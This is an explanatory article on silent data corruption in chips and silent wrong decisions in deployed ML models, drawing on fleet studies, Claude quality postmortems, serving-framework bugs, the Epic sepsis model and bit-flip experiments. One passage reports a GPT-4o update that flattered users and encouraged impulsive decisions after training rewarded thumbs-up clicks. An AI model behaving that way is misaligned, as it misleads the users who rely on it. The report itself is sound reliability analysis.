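# Silent wrong decisions in machine-learning systems and silent data corruption in hardware: which detection and diagnosis methods transfer

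## What is silent data corruption, and what is a silent wrong decision?

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error, so software uses the result as if it were right. For example, a processor might multiply two numbers and return the wrong product, and the program then stores the value, passes it on and finishes normally. Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Their defences include checksums, running a computation twice, testing conditions that must always hold, and screening whole fleets of machines for defective chips.

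A silent wrong decision is a wrong output from a deployed machine-learning model that a person or another program acts on without any alarm, whatever the cause. For example, a bank's model might turn down a borrower who would have repaid. The cause might be a defective chip, a mistake in the software around the model, or something wrong the model learned from its training examples. These cases look alike to the bank because each time it receives a well-formed but wrong answer on time. Whether a method for detecting silent data corruption in hardware can also catch silent wrong decisions depends on what the method compares an answer with.

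### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for the terms reliability engineers share. It defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or supposed cause of an error.

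A manufacturing defect in a processor's multiplier is a fault. It stays dormant until a program multiplies numbers that trigger it. The multiplier then produces a wrong result, which is an error. If that result ends up in a customer's bill, the billing service has failed.

Many errors never reach the program's output. A later instruction may overwrite the wrong value, the program may not need it, or unplanned redundancy may cancel it out. Engineers call this masking. A masked error does no harm, but the defect that caused it remains in the machine.

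Avižienis and colleagues also classify failures by whether the system signals them to its users. In their terms, SDC that reaches a user is an unsignaled content failure, meaning that the user receives wrong information without a warning. They use "silent failure" only for a system that delivers nothing, such as a server that stops sending messages. The "silent" in "silent data corruption" refers instead to the missing warning, since the system still produces output.

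### Machines that fail without stopping

Most software is designed on the assumption that a broken machine stops. A system is fail-stop if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. In a fleet of thousands of servers, a crash is easy to notice, so other machines can take over the work and restart the job from its last good state. A machine that keeps running but returns wrong numbers does not trigger this recovery, and the wrong numbers can spread, so one defective chip can corrupt computations on other machines.

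In 2021 two large operators reported silent data corruption in their own machines. *Cores that don't count*, a paper from Google (Govindaraju, 2021), called the fail-stop picture, in which a faulty processor simply stops, a fiction that good manufacturing had long made harmless. Google had found cores (the units of a processor that execute instructions) that occasionally miscomputed even though they had passed the manufacturer's tests. These "mercurial" cores, as the paper calls them, are extremely rare. The defect may be in one component that only certain instructions use, so a small change in a program can greatly change how often errors occur. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* described a core that computed the size of a non-empty file as zero, after which rows went missing from a database.

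Neither company gave an exact rate. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first precise one, from tests of more than one million processors in Alibaba's cloud over 32 months. The tests used a suite of 633 programs from the chip manufacturer and found that 361 processors per million, or 0.036%, caused SDC. (The paper prints this as 3.61‱, meaning per ten thousand, which is easy to misread as a percentage.) Tests before the machines entered service caught about nine tenths of the defective processors. Regular tests of machines in service found the rest, some of which had passed several earlier rounds. Every processor design in the fleet included defective processors, at rates from about 8 to 929 per million, and newer designs did not have lower rates than older ones.

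Google's later figures are higher. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate about 1,000 SDC-causing chips per million, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms. They report the problem in both ordinary processors and accelerators, which are chips specialised for machine-learning arithmetic. Meta (2025) also estimates about one silent-corruption fault per thousand devices, whereas bit flips from radiation, an older and better-known problem, had fallen to one per million.

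These numbers are not directly comparable. Alibaba counted only ordinary processors and used one manufacturer's tests, while Google's platforms had been in service for different lengths of time and its tests had improved over that period. Both teams also know that their tests miss some defects, and Mitra and colleagues treat their counts as a lower bound. The order of magnitude is still reasonably secure. Between a few hundred and a couple of thousand chips per million compute wrong results without reporting an error, and in the Alibaba study the manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor.

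A defective chip still computes correctly nearly all the time. When Google tested processors it already knew were defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 1,200 hours. Large training jobs still encounter silent data corruption because they use so many chips. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored the training of large language models at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that train most such models) and detected 18 incidents. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

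### Why memory protection does not cover arithmetic

Computers have long protected memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). The memory stores a few extra bits computed from each piece of data, then recomputes them when the data is read and compares the two. The simplest version is a parity bit. The word 1011 has three ones, so the memory adds another 1 to make the count even. If radiation later changes the word to 1001, the total count becomes odd, which reveals the error. Stronger codes use several extra bits to identify which bit flipped and correct it.

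All of this works because a memory only has to return what was written to it. An adder produces a new number, so there is no stored copy of the right answer to check it against. If it adds 5 and 7 and gets 13, the memory computes check bits for 13, and every later read passes the check. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason why the basic technique for storage and memory hardly applies to a processor's instructions. The check itself also runs on a processor. In one case Wang and colleagues describe, a storage application repeatedly reported that users' data did not match its checksum, and weeks of debugging led to a processor that was miscalculating the checksums.

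Engineers can build arithmetic units that check themselves. Some chips include partial checks of this sort, and safety-critical systems even duplicate whole units, but Mitra and colleagues judge that such protection requires a lot of extra energy, time and chip area in commodity hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what lighter protections miss, using 23 GPUs with confirmed SDC from ByteDance's clusters. ECC protected the memory, but the memory was not the source of the corruption. The number of ECC errors a GPU logged did not correlate with its number of silent errors. The GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and status registers also looked like those of healthy devices, and Zheng, Wang and colleagues conclude that only checking the output itself can reveal the defect.

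### How a learned model computes

A machine-learning model can be treated here as a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the formula's outputs fit a large collection of examples. In the simplest case, each example comes with a label, which is the known right answer. For a past loan, the label would be whether the borrower repaid. Running the trained model on a new input is called inference.

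In a neural network, the formula has layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. The last layer commonly produces logits, which are raw scores that a fixed rule turns into probabilities or a decision. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary each time it chooses the next one.

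Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. To save time and memory, large models do much of it in low-precision formats, which keep only a few digits of each number. The common bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits. The number 257 needs nine, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice, with rounding after each addition, therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. As a result, two healthy chips can get different results if they add the same numbers in a different order. This is called numerical nondeterminism, and it makes corruption harder to detect because a small discrepancy doesn't prove that a chip is faulty. Lei and colleagues found that a simple checksum in such formats either raises too many false alarms or misses real corruption.

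### Three causes of one wrong refusal

A toy loan model with a single layer shows how the same wrong decision can arise. It computes the logit 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debts − 1.5, with annual income and debts in thousands, and approves the loan if the logit is above zero. Suppose an applicant earns 40 thousand a year, owes 10 thousand, and would repay the loan. The logit should be 4 − 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the bank should lend.

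A **hardware fault** means that the chip or memory does not do what the program specifies. Here the chip gets one bit wrong in the product 4.0, which turns it into 2.0 in the standard binary format for such numbers. The logit comes out at −1.5, so the model refuses the loan.

In an **implementation fault**, the chips work, but the software, compiler or configuration computes something other than the specified model. For example, an engineer might change the application form so that it records monthly instead of annual income. The model then receives 3.33 instead of 40, the logit falls to about −3.2, and every machine in the data centre produces the same refusal.

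A **model error** occurs when the system computes exactly what was specified, with no malfunction, and the answer is still wrong. Suppose training set the weight for debt to 0.3 because people with large debts in the bank's old records mostly defaulted, but this applicant's debt is a student loan of a kind that people usually pay off. The model as specified now gives 4 − 3 − 1.5 = −0.5.

A hardware fault during training can become a model error at inference. If a defective GPU corrupts the training arithmetic, the damage goes into the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues describe training runs that continued after such corruption and saved damaged copies of the model. Healthy machines running one of those copies will reproduce its mistakes, and testing those machines would not reveal the error.

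### What a check has to compare with

Suppose the bank doubts the refusal and does a reference execution, which means running the same model on the same input on a machine it trusts and comparing the results. If a chip fault caused the refusal, the second run gives 0.5 instead of −1.5, which exposes the fault. This test would miss the monthly-income mistake, because the trusted machine runs the same software and also gets −3.2. To catch that mistake, the bank needs an independent implementation, or someone to calculate the result by hand from the model's written description. None of these checks would catch the model error, because they all give the same −0.5.

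That difference determines which hardware methods transfer to learned systems. A hardware check compares a result with what the program should have computed, or with some property that the correct result must have. Zheng and colleagues give the strictest version of this principle: a deterministic computation must give bit-for-bit identical outputs for identical inputs, so any departure from a healthy chip's output means a hardware defect. When a model makes an error, the result matches what the program should have computed, so such a check finds no mismatch. Whether a hardware method can detect model errors therefore depends on where its comparison value comes from. If the value comes from the model's own computation, the method can detect faults in how the model ran, but not a wrong decision by a model that ran correctly.

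In the older reliability vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a service fails either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. Hardware and implementation faults cause the first kind of failure. A model error is the second kind if we treat the trained weights as the specification.

As a matter of definition, it seems fair to object to that proviso, because the bank's real specification was arguably "lend to people who will repay", and by that standard the model error is a breach like any other. But the objection doesn't help with detection, because no program can compute the right answer from that specification. If one could, the bank would not have needed to train a model. Avižienis and colleagues note that people may recognise a failure of this sort only afterwards, from its consequences, and that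 it can take judgement to say whether it was a failure at all.

Software testers call the missing check an oracle, meaning any procedure for determining whether an output is right. William Howden used the term in a 1981 survey, quoted on the software-testing website DevelopSense, in which an oracle could be a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal statement of requirements. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use "the oracle problem" to mean the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They note that without an automatic oracle, a person has to decide.

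We can check for a hardware fault by rerunning the computation on a healthy chip and using its result as the oracle. The most direct oracle for a model error is the label, but labels tend to be expensive or late. In lending, some never arrive, because an applicant whom the bank refuses gets no chance to repay that loan, and the bank doesn't learn whether the refusal was a mistake.

Weaker oracles can reject some wrong answers even when the right answer is unknown. If the loan model approved an applicant and then refused the same applicant at a higher income, with nothing else changed, most lenders would conclude, without waiting to see who repays, that something was wrong with the model. But a check like this has to come from people's knowledge of lending, not from the model's weights, and a model that passes it can still refuse someone it should have approved.

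## How do deployed models go wrong without raising an alarm?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published two detailed accounts of how its products gave worse answers for weeks before its engineers found out why. In 2025, all the causes were mistakes in the software around the model. In 2026, one cause was a software mistake, and the other two were deliberate changes that worked as designed.

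### Three bugs in Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August 2025 users began to complain about poor answers, and at first the company could not tell these complaints from the ordinary variation in user feedback. Its account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), attributes the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

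The longest-lasting bug was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. From 5 August, some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to those servers and got worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so after one misrouted request, a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the errors began, and had it running on every platform by 18 September.

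On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured its TPU servers (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips). An optimisation meant to make them faster then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and syntax errors appeared in code. The problem lasted until 28 August for the Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. The chips were working as configured, although a failing chip might also be expected to produce errors like a stray Thai word in an English sentence.

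The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip, and it affected how Claude picks its next token (a word or part of a word). Claude draws each token at random, according to computed probabilities. To avoid nonsense, the software first discards the unlikely tokens, keeping just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to reach a set total, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

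Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97, "Lyon" 0.015 and "the" 0.01. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps all three, because the first two add up to only 0.985. It then picks "Paris" nearly every time.

Ranking the tokens takes time when the probabilities are spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k. It finds the most probable tokens quickly and was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. Because of the compiler bug, it sometimes dropped the most probable token. In the example, "Paris" would be missing from the list, and Claude could write a fluent sentence about Lyon.

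A workaround for another problem had been hiding the bug in approximate top-k for some time. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that its TPU software occasionally lost the most probable token. Engineers later traced that problem to rounding. The model computed its probabilities in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, but the compiler had moved some steps to 32 bits, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 the engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

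The resulting errors were hard to trace because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on how many requests the server was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and even whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log that customers could read at the time, records that the problem affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic also found signs of it in Opus 3 and reversed the change there on 12 September.

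All three bugs are implementation faults, because the chips worked and the weights were right. A reference execution can in principle expose such a fault, and one did expose the compiler bug. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the wrong ranking on a TPU and gave the correct one on an ordinary processor.

They wrote that program only after they knew where to look. Before a release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations, measurements of speed, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users. None of this showed the decline. McAllister gives several reasons:

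- The evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake later in the same answer.
- Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.
- Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported, and those were the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.
- Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the routing.

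Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, some of which now run continuously on production servers, and a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also replaced approximate top-k with an exact ranking, which is slightly slower. Some engineers thought the plan relied too heavily on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn on "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks that one part of a program returns a known correct result. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug, because a test can compare the approximate ranking with an exact one and needs no labels. But a small test that runs the ranking step alone could easily miss a bug that appears only with certain batch sizes and neighbouring operations.

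### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Half a year later users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the decline in quality to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect programs that called the model directly through Anthropic's API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default, and on 7 April the company restored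 the high default.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change to how Claude Code handles old reasoning. The tool normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the model can take into account why it made an edit or ran a command. With the change, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour's pause, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning at every later turn of the session, and the model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

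This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

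On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the instructions that the product places before every conversation. The line was meant to curb long-winded answers, and it limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

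The deletion bug is an implementation fault. The lower effort and the prompt line led to model errors in the sense used here, although the weights had not changed. A deployed model's specification includes its prompt and settings as well as its weights, and the software carried out both changes as specified. A reference execution with the same prompt and effort level would have agreed with the answers users received. Anthropic had to compare the new specification with the old one, on tasks where it could tell good results from bad ones, to detect the drop in quality.

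A reference execution would catch the deletion bug only if it started from the full session and used a correct version of Claude Code. Claude Code had already removed the reasoning by the time a request reached the model, so a trusted machine that ran the model on that request would confirm the answer. The bank in the earlier example has the same problem with its monthly-income mistake.

### Silent errors in open-source serving software

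Anthropic's accounts cover one company. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of failure in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving frameworks, which run a language model efficiently for many users at once. They searched the projects' public bug reports for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", then read the candidates by hand. They collected 90 silent errors, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang, and analysed the 70 that developers had already resolved.

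The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a loss of accuracy, meaning the text looked valid but the model scored worse on standard benchmarks. In other cases the framework produced gibberish or endless repetition, gave different results for identical inputs under different configurations, or returned malformed data that broke the program receiving it.

The causes were spread fairly evenly:

| Where the cause lay | Share | Example |
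|---|---|---|
| The serving framework itself | 30.6% | errors in the logic that schedules and batches work |
| The framework's version of a particular model | 25.5% | a wrong parameter or chat template |
| Kernels, the low-level routines that run on the chip | 24.5% | errors in a fast attention routine |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | a long sum in bfloat16 that accumulates rounding errors |

These shares match counts of 30, 25, 24 and 19 out of 98, which suggests that Gu and colleagues put some of the 70 bugs in more than one category. The shares cover only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and resolved, so they do not measure how often serving software goes wrong.

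The precision bugs are the hardest to classify under the three kinds of cause. The code contains no logical mistake, and some rounding is normal on healthy chips. But if a running sum in bfloat16 accumulates enough error to make the answers worse, the software no longer computes the specified model closely enough, so it seems reasonable to count this as an implementation fault too.

A bug in vLLM cut the score of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. No error or warning appeared, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. The bug affected the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Some of Gemma 3's attention layers use a sliding window that limits each token to nearby tokens, while others also give access to earlier ones, but vLLM applied the window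 to all of them.

Gu and colleagues print a faulty version's answer to a word problem about a food order. The answer correctly prices the sandwiches at $15, the crisps at $3 and the biscuits at $2, but then adds these up as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45, puts the delivery fee at $9 and gives a total of $100. The same model in Hugging Face Transformers, a slower but widely trusted implementation, adds the items to $20 and reaches the correct total of $29. A reader who redid the sum would spot the mistake, but the wrong answer has the same layout and confident tone as the right one. EKKA, Gu and colleagues' system for diagnosing these bugs, uses such trusted implementations as its oracle.

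### When the model itself is wrong

A trusted implementation would not have helped with the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US vendor of hospital software, released the model, which gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version as a regression with fixed coefficients. Like the toy loan model, it was essentially a weighted sum, with the same weights at every hospital.

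Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model before Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. They took the records of about 38,000 hospital stays and used a separate definition of sepsis to identify who had developed it. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model gave no alert for 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for nearly one in five of all patients.

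In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. Epic also treated the moment when a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics, as the start of the illness. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and was of little use for the cases they missed. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently, but by the Michigan team's definition this was a model error.

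Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 patient visits at four US health systems and found areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92. This was clearly better than the old version, which ran silently at the same hospitals and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But with the new version's alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

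The labels in this newer test can also leave out sepsis cases, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model did not flag a case and clinicians never treated it, the study could not count it as a miss.

A more recent model error reached far more people but lasted only days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training probably caused this. Part of the training rates the model's responses and adjusts its weights to make highly rated ones more likely. For this update OpenAI had added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes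 weakened the main rating, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. The servers ran the new weights correctly throughout, but by Sunday 27 April usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and the next day the company began a full return to the previous version.

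### Why people noticed before the measurements did

In both Anthropic incidents, complaints alerted the company before its own tests did. Part of the reason is that chance variation in benchmark scores can hide a small drop in quality. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, its score would typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points from one set of questions to another (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000)). If a routing bug affects 0.8% of requests and makes every affected answer wrong, the expected score falls by only 0.64 points, half of that variation. Even if the bug misroutes 16% of requests, the expected fall only equals the variation if one in ten of the misrouted requests that would have been answered correctly is now answered wrongly. If the benchmark bypasses the faulty router, the bug does not affect the score.

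People who use a model all day are more likely to encounter a rare fault. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). Real requests were not independent, because routing was sticky and the share of misrouted requests rose in late August. Still, McAllister reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Sticky routing also caused bad answers to come in runs, which are easier to notice than single errors.

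But users can only report what they can see. A programmer notices when the tool no longer takes an earlier decision into account, but a nurse who gets no sepsis alert has nothing to report. The Michigan researchers needed later medical records to find the missed cases. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, but their clicks had helped to produce it and their reactions in the trial had helped to get it released.

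None of these failures began with a defective chip, but this is only weak evidence that hardware faults are rare in deployed models. Gu and colleagues searched reports of software bugs, and a chip that occasionally corrupts an answer would look to users much like the compiler bug did. The chip fault would also be harder to reproduce, because the same request would work on almost every other machine.

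## What does a hardware fault do to a neural network's output?

Most hardware faults are masked, meaning they leave the output unchanged. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) flipped one random bit per run inside 30 image-recognition networks, and in 96% to 99% of runs the network gave the same answer as before. The remaining faults can do severe damage, and during training some cause lasting harm while the metrics engineers usually watch look normal.

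### Why most corrupted values do no harm

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and seven for the mantissa, which holds its digits. An ordinary positive number equals 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128), where E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers. For 0.5, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and M is 0. A single flip turns 0.5 into one of these values:

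| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 1.0 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | about 2 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping an exponent bit worth p multiplies the number by 2^p if the bit was 0 and divides it by 2^p if the bit was 1. Numbers smaller than 2 have a 0 in the highest exponent bit, so a flip there makes them enormous, but numbers from 1 up to 2 become infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Any later sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

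*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tested flips at every bit position in a small language model's matrix multiplications, corrupting about one training step in ten. Only flips in the five highest exponent bits measurably worsened the trained model or produced NaN.

Later operations can also shrink a large error. Normalisation, which many networks apply between layers, rescales a list of activations to a standard size. One common version divides them by their root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares). In a list of 4,096 activations of size 1, a fault that turns one of them into 8 raises the root mean square by less than 1%, so the other values hardly change. If the fault turns that activation into a million instead, the root mean square becomes about 15,600. Division then reduces the corrupted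 value to 64, but it also shrinks the 4,095 correct values to almost zero.

Softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1, limits errors in a similar way. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the scores 5, 2 and 1 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If a fault changes the last score to −1,000, its weight drops to zero and the other two barely move. If the fault changes it to +1,000 instead, that score gets all the weight. The weights still add up to 1, so checking them for abnormally large numbers would not reveal the fault.

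The final decision masks errors too. The toy loan model approves any applicant whose logit is above zero, so an applicant with a logit of 0.5 is still approved if corruption changes it to 0.3 or 5,000.

### A network's own mistakes and those caused by faults

Laskar and colleagues also compared the wrong answers caused by bit flips with the networks' mistakes on fault-free hardware. They sorted the labels of two standard image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by how a self-driving car should react to each object. Under this grouping, mistaking a bus for a cab is harmless because the car would brake for either, but mistaking a bus for an albatross is dangerous.

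When a bit flip changed a network's answer, the change was dangerous in 37% of cases on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet. These shares were 2.3 and 4.1 times as high as among the mistakes the networks made without a fault, which tended to be close to the correct answer. For example, a network might classify a baby as a girl without any fault, but a fault could cause it to classify the baby as a snail.

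Laskar and colleagues conclude that networks in safety-critical systems probably need protection from hardware faults, but their ratios compare how serious the mistakes are without accounting for how often they happen. Without any fault, the ImageNet networks misclassified about a quarter of the images, and about 6% of those mistakes were dangerous, or about 1.6% of all images. If a bit flipped in every run, about 2% of the flips would change the answer and 26% of those changes would be dangerous, or about 0.5% of all images. Real faults are far rarer than that, so for models like these, the model's own errors were clearly the larger source of dangerous answers, though newer networks make fewer errors of their own.

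### How often corruption affects training

A temporary fault during inference can spoil one answer, but during training it can change the weights, which every later step builds on. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions for a batch of examples and a formula computes the loss, which is higher when the predictions are worse. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Finally, a program called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

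Google expected SDC to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days to SDC. Meta's training job used about 16,000 GPUs, so the rate was roughly one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues' count at ByteDance works out to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems or SDC in a run on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, after investigations that took from several hours to several days.

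While training Gemini 2.5, Google immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious, using software that gives identical results for identical inputs. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. The other 94% did not confirm a hardware fault, so a suspicious metric alone is weak evidence of a bad chip. The one-in-6,700 figure omits any corruption that left the metrics looking normal.

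### Training on machines known to be faulty

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied what corruption does when nobody intervenes. They paired each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption with a healthy server, and trained the same model on both at the same time. Their compiler fixed the order of all operations, so healthy servers produced identical results and any difference within a pair came from corruption.

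An error in one layer also changes the inputs of the next, so a simple comparison would mix new errors with inherited ones. Ma and colleagues separated them by comparing the two servers' results after each attention or feed-forward block (the two main parts of a layer in these models), then overwriting the faulty server's values with the healthy server's. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this test. On the worst server, 2.89% of the attention blocks' output values in the forward pass were wrong. On all but two servers, the average share of wrong values stayed below 2 in 10,000 for every type of block. The errors often came in bursts. At its worst, one server produced values that differed from the correct ones by more than 100 times the correct value.

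Next, Ma and colleagues let errors build up through a whole training step and copied in the healthy weights only at the end. Even on the worst server, the length of the gradient error was at most 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the faulty servers train without any correction. The loss curves were nearly identical to those of the healthy server, but the weights moved steadily further from the healthy server's. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. Most servers drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. They infer that a fault only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss (how sharply it changes as the weights change) then drives the paths apart. They conclude that the models were heading for different optima (sets of weights that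 give a low loss).

A hardware fault during training can lead a model to a different optimum without making it less accurate. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. On one set, OpenBookQA, the models that differed from the healthy one gave different answers to about 14% to 17% of questions. Shuffling the training examples differently on a healthy server changed more of the answers, 18.7%.

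But some runs had sudden jumps in the loss, called loss spikes. Training recovered from them on two servers. On a third, a spike came near the end of training on the CosmosQA questions, and the final model got every test question wrong, while the healthy server's model got 91% right. A failure this large is easy to notice if someone tests the model before using it.

Training settings affect how much harm a faulty server does. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained on 12 faulty servers and varied the learning rate, which controls how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. At the usual rate, the final loss on the worst server was only 0.17% higher than on the healthy one. At ten times that rate, five servers did significantly worse than the healthy one, and training on one server broke down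 altogether. The higher rate also gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware, so an engineer tuning for quality might well choose the setting that makes faults more harmful.

Training was most vulnerable at the start. When Pei and colleagues used the same high rate but started from a model that a healthy server had trained for 2,000 steps, the worst final loss was only 0.05% higher. Model size also mattered, as one server trained the default model without errors but produced NaN with a much wider one.

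### Recomputing a suspicious step

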